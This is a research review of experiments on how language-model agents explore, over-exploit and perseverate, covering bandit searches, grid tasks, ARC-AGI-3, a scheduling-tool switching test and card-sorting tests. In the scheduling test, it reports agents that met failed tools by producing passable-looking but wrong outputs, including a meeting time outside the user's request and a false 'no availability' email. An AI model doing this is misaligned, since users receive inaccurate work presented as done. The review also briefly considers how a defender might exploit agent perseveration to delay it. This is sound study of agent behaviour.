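Every choice in a bandit task earns something, but a search is scored only on the best option found, so trying a poor one uses up a query and does no other harm. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three such searches for *Failing to Explore*, each with a trap: a mediocre solution that is easy to find early. They told the models to get the highest score they could within a fixed number of queries, and compared the results with those of simple rules that take a few lines of code.

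In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve. With each query, it names a position between 0 and 10 and learns the curve's height there. The curve has seven broad hills, none higher than 5, and one narrow peak of height 20. An agent that finds a low hill can waste all its queries climbing it. The simple rule spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and places the rest close to the best point it has found.

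TreeSearch is a branching network of 772 points with hidden rewards, and the agent can only query points next to those it has already seen. Three of the entrances lead to trap chains, where rewards start high but then hardly improve. Another three lead to chains that start low but rise steadily to the highest rewards. The trap chains are also longer, so following one to its end takes more queries. The simple rule picks its next point at random from those available, favouring points that follow a high reward. This preference also draws it towards the traps, but the randomness keeps it trying other branches.

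In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition that requires four particular switches to be set correctly. No other condition involves those four, so getting three of them right scores no more than getting none right. An agent that misses this condition can't score above 40 out of 120, or 0.33. A random setting meets it one time in sixteen. The simple rule spends half of its queries on random settings, so with 36 queries it tries 18 of them and meets the condition in about 69% of runs in that half alone. It then improves its best setting one switch at a time.

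The table shows average scores as a share of the best possible, for one instance of each task and at least 40 runs per model.

| | HillSearch, 36 queries | HillSearch, 48 | TreeSearch, 36 | TreeSearch, 48 | TreeSearch, 60 | MaxSatSearch, 36 | MaxSatSearch, 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
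| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Simple rule | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The simple rules beat all ten model setups the researchers tested, on every task and with every budget. Tests on 50 instances of each task showed the same overall pattern. In TreeSearch with 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.58 and the simple rule scored 0.94. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did much better there than GPT-5, so a generally stronger model didn't necessarily explore better.

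Extra queries helped the models less than they helped the simple rules. Records of failed runs by Qwen2.5-7B show that it over-exploited compared with those rules, which explains the difference. In HillSearch, it spread its first six queries over the range and placed the other 42 around low hills. In TreeSearch, it followed one branch to the end, however poor the rewards were. In MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few switches at a time.

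The comparison favours the rules a little, because the same people set the traps and wrote the rules. GPT-5 also ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, and more reasoning might have helped it, although medium reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's score in every column of the table.

### Why parallel runs and summaries helped

JafariRaviz and colleagues then split the same total budget among four agents, each with 12 queries. The agents worked on the same problem without seeing each other's results, and only the best result counted. In TreeSearch, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 with one run of 48 queries to 0.94 with four runs of 12.

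Splitting the queries across four short runs can't help an optimal searcher. A single run with 48 queries could make every query the four short runs made and find the same best answer. It could also use all its early results to choose later queries, while separate runs can't share results. This proof applies only to the best possible strategies, and the models weren't using one.

Suppose that success means reaching some target score, and write q(x) for the chance that one run succeeds with budget x. Splitting the budget among p runs helps when

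1 − [1 − q(x/p)]ᵖ > q(x).

The left side is the chance that at least one of the short runs succeeds. If a full-length run succeeds 30% of the time and a quarter-length run 15% of the time, four short runs give 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. If a run's chance of success were proportional to its length, a quarter-length run would succeed 7.5% of the time, and four of them would give only 27%. Splitting therefore helps when later queries add little to a long run's chance of success. This happens if the agent has committed to a branch by the tenth query and spends the rest following it, while a fresh run could commit to a different branch.

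The researchers prove that if q(x) grows as a power of x between 0 and 1, splitting helps when the chance of success is low enough. A model that already does well has less to gain from splitting. Qwen3-4B scored 0.91 in TreeSearch with one run, and no split improved on that. GPT-5's score in MaxSatSearch rose from 0.78 to 0.82 with two runs but fell slightly below 0.78 with three or four.

Their second remedy was to delete the transcript at intervals and continue from a summary. They tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, with a budget of 48 queries. At best, it raised the model's score from 0.33 to 0.62 in HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 in TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 in MaxSatSearch. All three improved scores are still below those of the simple rules.

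The summaries contained no new results, but besides shortening the text, they drew attention to options the agent hadn't tried. For HillSearch, the summary listed past queries in order of position, pointed out the gaps between them, and included a question about whether the model was stuck near a low hill. For TreeSearch, it listed the points the agent could query next, and for MaxSatSearch, it showed which switches the agent had nearly always left in the same position. The gain may have come from removing a long record of similar choices or from the reminders about what was still untried, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

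### Counting errors from actions alone

A low score doesn't always show what an agent did wrong. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) count both kinds of error from an agent's moves, without knowing its strategy or prescribing a best route.

Their agent moves one cell at a time around a grid and learns what a cell contains only by stepping on it. Some cells hold tasks, and most tasks have prerequisites. If the agent finds a task before meeting its prerequisites, it has to meet them elsewhere and come back. It wins by completing a final task. The tasks have meaningless symbols for names, so a model can't use general knowledge to guess their order.

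At each step, the method works out which cells are worth heading for:

| Situation | Cells worth heading for | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Unvisited cells | Explore |
| The final task is ready | The final task | Exploit |
| Another task is ready, and no unvisited cells remain | Ready tasks | Exploit |
| Another task is ready, and unvisited cells remain | Ready tasks and unvisited cells | Either |

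A move is an error if it neither enters one of these cells nor brings the agent closer to any of them. This test would miss an agent that shuttles back and forth between two targets, because each step takes it closer to one of them. The method therefore also scores wasted movement since the agent last made progress. The score rises when the agent closes a loop over old ground, or uses the same cell or passage more than twice. When there are several targets, a move that raises this score is also an error. The method records each error as an exploration error if the agent had to explore, an exploitation error if it had to exploit, and both if it could do either.

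Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including one open-weight model. Models that made fewer exploration errors succeeded more often. A linear fit of success to the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained nearly all of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947). The same fit for exploitation errors explained almost none (R² = 0.006).

The task itself produces some of this difference. An agent that never finds the necessary tasks can't win, and it may make few exploitation errors because it has so little to exploit. The figures therefore show that the weaker models lost because they failed to cover the map, but not that exploration matters more than exploitation in general. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded every time. Later in a run, Claude went straight to places it knew, while Gemini kept crossing unvisited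 cells on its way. Claude could take a familiar path even when a new one was equally short or shorter, but this repetitive habit didn't reduce its success rate.

An exploration error is not necessarily over-exploitation, since an agent may revisit a place because it has forgotten being there. When the harness supplied an organised account of what the environment had already revealed, with no new information, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, success rose from 51.9% to 88.9% and exploration error fell from 0.172 to 0.030. These gains suggest that forgetting was a large part of the problem.

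### Lock-in on a partner or a name

Showing an agent a good record of its past results doesn't always stop it from committing early to one option. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent pass arithmetic questions to one of two partners, which answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. In every round, the agent saw how often it had used each partner and how well each had done. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. In most runs, the agent settled on one partner, sometimes the worse one, within the first few rounds and used it for nearly all the rest.

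Choosing the wrong partner is only weak evidence that these agents over-exploit, because the partners are hard to tell apart. Even after 25 questions to each, the worse partner would have the better record about one time in five. The agents' early commitment is stronger evidence, because they settled on a partner after only a handful of answers, too few to show which was better. An agent that used the worse partner throughout got only five fewer answers right out of 50, on average.

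The researchers then tested larger groups of agents, where prompting each agent to balance exploration and exploitation often worked less well than picking partners at random. A separate algorithm that added a bonus for uncertainty did much better. Prompting did help in Park and colleagues' grid task, where a one-sentence instruction to explore gave GPT-4.1 its highest success rate of the four prompts they tried. One difference is that an agent on a grid can follow the instruction by moving to a new cell, whereas an agent choosing partners has to judge how much evidence is enough.

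An agent may also favour an option before it has any evidence. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) varied only the names of three options, which paid 75, 50 and 25 on average. Some names were random strings. Others suggested a ranking, such as "Highest" and "Lowest", and were either correct or had the top and bottom names swapped. In the simplest version each option always paid the same amount, so one try of each was enough to find the best. The scores below are the regret as a share of the largest possible regret, averaged over ten runs in which the model knew it was playing a bandit task.

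| Model | Random names | Correct ranking names | Swapped ranking names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Upper confidence bound rule | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the researchers presented the same problem as a series of clothing recommendations, OLMo's regret with swapped names was 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option in every round of every run. Gemini mostly stayed close to the reference rule, but its regret reached 0.56 in the clothing version when the names drew on everyday knowledge of clothes. A warning that names might mislead tended to reduce regret when the names were misleading and to increase it when they were accurate.

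The sign of the reward also affected how much the models explored. Subtracting 100 from every payoff made them explore much more, even though it left the differences between the options unchanged. The researchers then fixed the first choice and varied only the reward it returned, between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to try something else when that reward was below zero. They seem to have treated any positive reward as good enough, although they couldn't know whether it was without trying the other options.

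Familiar names can also improve performance. When Park and colleagues replaced the symbols in their grid task with steps of a pasta recipe, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, and it made more exploration errors than it had with the symbols. A test with familiar names therefore measures a model's prior assumptions as well as its ability to learn.

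### Models compared with people

None of the experiments so far shows whether people would do better. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) gave people and language models the same task. Each game has four buttons that light up red or green. One shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to say which one is different. The presses earn nothing, which separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion.

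Of 50 participants, 46 completed all 100 games. They found the right button in about 61% of games on average, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy and 25% for guessing. The best models did about as well as people overall. To separate poor sampling from poor inference, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have found the right button from the evidence each player gathered. The gap between 67.8% and that rate measures poor sampling, and the gap between that rate and the player's actual success rate measures poor inference.

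Several models that reasoned at length matched or outperformed people at inference. Every model did worse than people at sampling, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one of the 36 model setups. Among eight models tested with both less and more reasoning, more reasoning reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0 points.

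This weakness in gathering evidence is different from over-exploitation. The best strategy in this task is always to press the button that currently seems most likely to be the odd one, which involves a lot of repetition. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose its presses almost independently of the evidence. The game also hid up to three buttons at random in each round, which tested what players did when their favourite was unavailable. People followed the best strategy more closely than the models did, especially when their favourite was hidden.

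Models and people differed less on a standard bandit task with fixed payoffs. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) distinguishes directed exploration, which means choosing options because they are uncertain, from random exploration, which is closer to noise. Models without extended reasoning had regret similar to people's, and reasoning raised their directed exploration to human levels.

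When evidence is noisy, models can also retest promising options too much or too little. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated laboratory campaigns in which each measurement of a candidate could be misleadingly high or low. An agent had to divide a limited budget of measurements between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Three of the five models spent most of their budget on retests, and one relied too readily on single readings on a set of artificial data. On those data, every model's final choice was worse than a basic scripted strategy's.

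The three that repeated too many tests had run short of new candidates worth trying. When the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates, they repeated fewer tests, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data. Here too, the excess repetition came from a lack of alternatives rather than a tendency to stick with what had worked.

### ARC-AGI-3

The strongest evidence that newer models can explore comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the organisation ARC Prize launched in March 2026. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or goal. The player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels of a game keep its basic mechanics and add new elements.

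The score rewards completing levels in few actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the baseline. According to *VISTA* (2026), an agent receives full credit for a level if it matches the baseline, up to 115% if it uses fewer actions, partial credit if it uses more, and nothing if it doesn't finish. A typical person therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

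At the launch, the best verified score by a frontier model was 0.51%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, attributed the gap between people and AI systems partly to the systems' limited exploration strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on the standard setup, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

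Better models account for only part of the rise. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

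Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated because they reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. But the reruns can't explain a rise from 13%.

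GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% with memory features designed for it. ARC Prize reports that in one such run the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. An agent that kept repeating useless actions could not have finished in so few.

But ARC-AGI-3 tests a different kind of exploration from a bandit task. Its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and one try is enough to learn it. In a bandit task, an agent choosing between two partners who are right 60% and 50% of the time has to try each one many times, because any single result may be luck. ARC-AGI-3 games also offer few rewards along the way, so an agent rarely meets an early success to settle for. A model that does very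 well on them might still commit too early when payoffs are noisy or when a mediocre option gives an immediate reward.

### Older models and unchanging payoffs

Most of the evidence for early commitment comes from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested models from 2023. GPT-5 was the strongest model in both the three search tasks, where it used minimal reasoning, and the test with two partners. The results on ARC-AGI-3 contradict Choi and colleagues' general claim that weak exploration is a fundamental limitation of current agents. The grid task is now too easy to separate the best models, since two of them succeeded every time in April.

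None of those four experiments included GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether it still commits too early when payoffs are noisy. GPT-5's poor results in TreeSearch suggest that greater general ability doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid this. Training may matter too. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks reduced the share of the environment that Qwen3-4B explored from 28.5% to 18.8%.

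Testing newer models on the same tasks would still reveal very little about perseveration. When payoffs never change, staying with the best option forever is correct, so an agent that couldn't stop choosing it would score the same as one that was ready to leave. Perhaps some of the agents that settled on the better partner in the experiment by Choi and colleagues would have dropped it after a few wrong answers, and others would have kept choosing it regardless.

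Suppose two agents have each chosen option B for 40 rounds and been paid 28 times, and both remember that option A paid half the time. B then stops paying. One agent judges B by its average over all rounds, which falls below A's 0.5 only after 17 failures in a row. The other judges B by the last ten rounds and would typically switch to A after about four failures. Their records before the change are identical. A short memory is a disadvantage when payoffs are fixed, because the agent discards useful evidence and may abandon B after a run of bad luck, but it helps the agent recover sooner when payoffs change.

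Good performance with fixed payoffs doesn't carry over to tasks where payoffs change. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, models without extended reasoning had regret similar to people's when payoffs were fixed. Their regret grew much faster than people's when payoffs changed over time.

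## Experiments in which the working strategy stops working

To test whether an agent can abandon a strategy, an experimenter has to make the strategy fail. Ye did this by switching off the tools that language model agents relied on. Other researchers have given models the card-sorting and reversal tests that psychologists use on people and animals. The results seem to conflict. One agent kept calling disabled tools for 50 turns, yet several older models beat people at card sorting. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers told the models, whether the models could reason before answering, and what counted as a mistake.

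### Three groups of tools, only one of which works

In the main version of Ye's test, the agent is a scheduling assistant that handles 90 requests in a row, such as finding time for a 75-minute meeting between two people on a Tuesday morning and drafting a message about it. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free slot. The tools all take the same inputs and return the same kind of answer, differing only in name and description. Only one group works at any moment, and calls to the other two return a bare failure message.

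Group A works for the first 15 turns, where a turn is one request and everything the agent does about it. Group B works from turn 16 to turn 40. Ye then continues the run in three copies. A starts working again in the first, C works for the first time in the second, and B keeps working in the third. After turn 65 each copy splits three ways again, which gives nine endings. The agent gets no warning of any change. The copy in which nothing changes is the control, because an agent that does badly there too was already doing badly before turn 40.

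Ye ran the whole tree 16 times with each of four models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. No run was long enough for the harness to shorten the record, so every agent had its full history of successes and failures in the prompt.

A perfect agent would lose almost nothing in this test. Each tool either always works or always fails, and the agent can make several calls in one turn, so it can find the new group in the same turn that the old one first fails. The mice that Lebedeva and colleagues tested had a harder problem because their better option sometimes failed by chance.

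### Accuracy and completion

Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, multiplies together one number for each stretch of the run after turn 15:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K.

Each s is the share of the agent's slot-finding calls in that stretch that went to the working group. Suppose that C replaces B after turn 40, and consider three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Calls in turns 16–40, when B works | Calls in turns 41–65, when C works | Accuracy | Requests completed in turns 41–65 |
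|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches cleanly | B only | C only | 1 × 1 = 1 | All |
| Sticks with B | B only | B only | 1 × 0 = 0 | None |
| Calls several groups | A and B equally | A, B and C equally | 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.17 | All |

A request counts as completed if the agent calls at least one working slot-finding tool, uses the other tools the job requires, and takes no forbidden action such as sending the message. Extra calls to dead tools don't affect completion. The third agent therefore does its whole job, but its accuracy is close to that of the second agent, which does none of it. Ye reports completion separately because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

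### Committing to one route or keeping several

The table shows the share of requests that the real agents completed in turns 41–65, depending on what happened after turn 40. The last column gives their accuracy on the path where C took over.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time | Accuracy when C takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 0.14 |
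| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 0.38 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 0.15 |

All four models did worse when they had to find a group that had never worked before. Going back to A was much easier, at least for GPT-5.5 and MiMo, perhaps because they had never entirely stopped calling it.

Ye distinguishes two patterns, concentration and retention. In concentration, a model sticks to one group and misses the working one when it changes. Many DeepSeek runs followed this pattern, and each run tended to be either nearly all right or nearly all wrong. In retention, a model keeps calling the working group but calls others alongside it. GPT-5.5 called all three groups in about half of the turns after C took over. It has the best completion rate in that column but lower accuracy than DeepSeek. But when C first started working at turn 66, after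 A had come back in between, GPT-5.5 completed only 69% of requests.

Two transcripts show how agents missed the working group. One DeepSeek agent settled on A at the start and stayed with it, although the working group was first B and then C. At turn 41 it called two A tools, and both failed. It noted "All failed", took a time from a tool meant for comparing time zones, and drafted a message proposing 1:30 p.m. to a user who had asked for the morning. It handled the next 24 requests the same way. A MiMo agent roughly doubled its calls to A and B tools at turn 41, never tried C, and drafted an email saying there was no availability.

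These agents mentioned the failures in their written reasoning but never raised the idea of trying a different group. Clearer error messages didn't help much. When Ye replaced the bare failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's accuracy on one path went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek's averages with the two kinds of message were 0.36 and 0.34. These comparisons use only four or five runs with the new message.

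How many tool groups an agent uses also depends on how the tools are described. In two other settings, handling software incidents and managing cloud storage, Ye described the same tools either as rival providers or as parts of one service. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, agents used fewer groups per turn when the tools were described as rivals. With cloud storage, the rival descriptions took GPT-5.5 from calling all five groups to calling about one, which raised its accuracy because the group it settled on was usually the working one. Gemini went from about 3.5 groups to 1.2, but it settled on a group that didn't work, and its accuracy stayed near zero.

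The difference matters to a defender because closing a route might hold up an agent for a long time if it has committed to that route, but would hardly delay an agent that has kept pursuing several routes.

### When a wrong choice is perseveration

An agent can only perseverate on something it has already settled on, so Ye checked whether each agent had settled on B, meaning that at least 80% of its calls in turns 36–40 went to B. By this standard, DeepSeek had settled in 12 of 16 runs, Gemini in 10, and GPT-5.5 and MiMo in only two each.

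After C took over, the settled DeepSeek agents made no call to C in 36% of turns, and the settled Gemini agents made none in 71%. In those turns, the DeepSeek agents went back to B 100% of the time and the Gemini agents 93% of the time. A perfect agent would have found C straight away, so this is perseveration.

MiMo's failures are different because it was still dividing its calls between A and B when B stopped working, so it had no settled habit to give up. Ye attributes MiMo's results to difficulty in forming a preference. In many turns MiMo also never tried C, which is closer to exploring too little.

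The 80% rule probably misses some perseveration because it applies only to B. The DeepSeek agent that stayed with A for 50 turns after A had stopped working is as clear a case of perseveration as any in the data, but it doesn't count as settled under the rule.

DeepSeek behaved the same way in a second harness, pi, where the working group changed from A to B to C and back to A over 60 turns. It called no working slot-finding tool in 72% of turns while B was the working group and 75% while C was, then recovered when A returned. GPT-5.5 again kept using the working group throughout. Ye also ran Claude Opus 4.8 six times in the original harness. When C became the working group, Opus behaved like GPT-5.5, calling C along with other groups and completing 99% of requests. When A started working again, Opus sent 97% of its calls to A.

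### An instruction that helped two of the four models

Ye then added a short instruction to the prompt telling the agent to keep using whichever tool had worked most recently, to move to a different group as soon as that tool failed, and to avoid mixing groups within a turn. The table compares 16 runs without the instruction and eight with it.

| Model | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Turns missing a new group, without it | Turns missing a new group, with it |
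|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

The two large gains have different causes. GPT-5.5 was already completing most requests, but its accuracy was low because it called several groups at once. The instruction told it not to do this, so much of its rise from 0.14 to 0.86 comes from making fewer unnecessary calls. DeepSeek's gain reflects better switching. On the path where A came back and C then took over at turn 66, nine of the 16 ordinary DeepSeek runs sent at most a fifth of their calls to C, compared with none of the instructed runs.

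In one instructed run, DeepSeek tried a B tool, an A tool and a C tool in the turn after the change, then used only C. The model could evidently switch when told to, but often didn't without the instruction. One paragraph in the prompt removed most of this habit, which is encouraging for people who want reliable agents but less so for a defender who hopes to exploit it. MiMo and Gemini hardly responded to the instruction, and Ye suggests that such models may need stronger prompts, outside control or further training.

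The instruction also nearly gives the agent the answer to this test. Switching after a single failure is right when tools never fail by chance, but wasteful when they do. If two options succeed 80% and 20% of the time, an agent that stays after each success and switches after each failure will use the better option 80% of the time and succeed in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of rounds. An agent that stayed with the better option despite failures would succeed in 80%.

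### Why models can beat people at card sorting

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 120 people and five models 64 rounds of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players match cards by a hidden rule (colour, shape or number). The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people.

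Every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people made fewer. An ideal player would also make more perseverative errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show rigidity. Suppose the rule changes from colour to shape. The player can't know this yet, so it sorts the next card by colour and makes one perseverative error. It then has to choose between shape and number, and half the time it tries number first and makes an error that isn't perseverative. On average, an ideal player makes one perseverative error and half an error of the other kind per rule change. A player who makes few careless mistakes will therefore make mostly perseverative errors. The number of perseverative errors per rule change is a better measure of rigidity than their share of all errors.

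The instructions also matter, because Li, Zhang and colleagues told both people and models that the rule would change periodically and that error messages meant it was time to adjust. A similar instruction greatly changed GPT-5.5's and DeepSeek's results in the tool test. The experiment shows that these models can switch rules when they expect to have to, but not that they would suspect a change nobody had mentioned.

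A warning is not enough by itself, however. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, also told their models that the rule would change. The six open-weight models they tested, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, sorted only 27% to 44% of cards correctly, while people typically manage 70% to 80%. Between 31% and 50% of the models' answers followed the previous rule, and the models didn't improve as they saw more cards under the new one.

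These two studies probably differ because de Langis and colleagues had their models answer without reasoning first, since people take the test under time pressure. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested the same three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without reasoning. Each player had 64 cards and completed a rule by sorting ten in a row correctly. When the models read the cards as text and answered at once, they averaged between 0.3 and 0.5 completed rules. When they reasoned step by step, they averaged between 4.6 and 5.0. Thirty people averaged 4.7.

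Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 6.3 perseverative errors per game when it reasoned. About five of those were unavoidable because it completed five rules. Hao and colleagues got nearly the same results when they disguised the test as a game about classifying alien planetary systems, which suggests that the models weren't relying on memory of a famous test.

Newer models do even better, at least with text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on card sorting. The best matched or outperformed people when the cards were presented as text. When the cards were pictures, weaker models often returned to a rule that the feedback had ruled out, or found the right rule and then stopped following it. Notes restating the current guess and the latest feedback tended to help on the harder picture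 version, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The human comparison included only 11 people, too few to establish small differences.

### Older failures to reverse

Models from 2024 did worse in tests. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of them, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a card-sorting task in which the rule changed every 12 cards, whether or not the model had learned it. An ideal player would get about one and a half cards wrong per rule change, for an accuracy of 88%. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

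| Cards | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Shape | 80% |
| 13–24 | Colour | 44% |
| 25–36 | Number | 26% |
| 37–48 | Shape | 76% |
| 49–60 | Colour | 47% |
| 61–72 | Number | 45% |

The models kept returning to sorting by shape, even when the rule they had just left was colour. DeepSeek similarly favoured the first tool group that worked. But shape was always the first rule in this test, so the models may simply have preferred sorting by shape. Ye partly addressed the same problem by changing the tools' roles in a few extra runs with GPT-5.5, and the newest group was still the hardest to switch to.

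*Reflection-Bench* also included a reversal test with two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, which swapped after 20 choices. The five models that scored below 50 out of 100 failed to adapt to the swap. Most of the others stayed with an option after a success and switched after a failure. This strategy can adapt to an unexpected swap, but it can't anticipate regular ones. In another test, one option was always rewarded, the other never was, and the two swapped every two choices. A player using the same strategy gets the first choice after each swap wrong and the second right, so it earns half of the available rewards. None of the 16 models worked out the pattern in 20 blocks.

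Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained to imitate people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, switched less reliably than the original Llama when the better option changed. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested both models on a game in which one option paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapping after 50 rounds. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the same option to the end. In others, it chose each option about half the time, as if at random. Centaur also made many more perseverative errors than people in card sorting, which was not part of its extra training.

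Centaur's training may have encouraged this. People in a reversal game repeat their last choice in most rounds, so a model that learns to predict repetition will be right nearly all the time and wrong mainly at the switch. Namazova and colleagues point out that even a simple rule that repeats the last choice with a fixed probability can predict such a player fairly well, though the rule would never adapt to a reversal if it played the game itself. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) found that models trained without any reward information still predicted simulated players' choices far better than chance, even when the players were choosing by reward. Good predictions of an agent's next move therefore don't show whether the agent is following rewards or habit.

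### Inferring a change from one error

When an action fails, a flexible learner can work out that the whole situation has changed, rather than just dropping that action. Zeng and Wang (2026) tested for this in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, using four made-up words. The player learns whether to answer "left" or "right" to each word, and at unannounced moments all four correct answers flip. A player who understands this can correct all four answers after one error, while one who learns each word separately will make an error on every word before recovering.

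After each flip, Zeng and Wang found the player's first error and looked at the next different word. They counted a session as showing inference if the player got such words right more often than chance. Models showed inference in a much smaller proportion of sessions than people did. Larger open-weight models showed it more often than small ones, and commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally showed it more often than the open ones. The open models saw a record of past rounds with the correct answers in place of their own, so they can't have failed by copying their own mistakes.

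The comparison with people is less fair because human and model sessions were filtered differently. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of their 58 human sessions because accuracy was below 80%, but kept a model's session as long as the model had learned the words better than chance. Blocks averaged about 23 rounds. A person with a perfect memory who relearned each word separately would make four errors per block and score about 83%, so a few slips would be enough to exclude them. The filter therefore probably removed many of the people who didn't infer the change, while keeping the models that didn't infer it.

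Training the open models on other sequences from the same kind of task raised the proportion of sessions showing inference from 16.2% to 76.1%. In another experiment, training the models only to make their internal representations of the hidden situation more consistent, without teaching them to predict the sequences, raised the proportion to 43.2%. The original weakness was therefore not a fixed limit of these models. However, the training used the same type of puzzle as the test, and neither result shows that the models became more flexible elsewhere.

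### Why card sorters look more flexible than tool users

Completion is a fairer measure than accuracy for comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-4o, which outperformed people at card sorting. A card sorter has to choose one card per round, but Ye's agents could freely call every group in every turn, and GPT-5.5 often did something close to that. Its accuracy of 0.14 therefore does not mean that it is worse at switching than GPT-4o. Judged by completion, it coped well with most changes.

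DeepSeek's failures are harder to explain away, but its situation also differed from a card sorter's. Card sorters know that there are three possible rules and that each "wrong" means they should try another. In the scheduling test, the agent isn't told that the tool groups are interchangeable or that only one works. An agent whose tools fail can also work around the problem, as the agent that took a time from the time-zone tool did, and finish with a draft that looks passable. It may be treating the failure as an obstacle to the current request rather than as evidence about the next 25.

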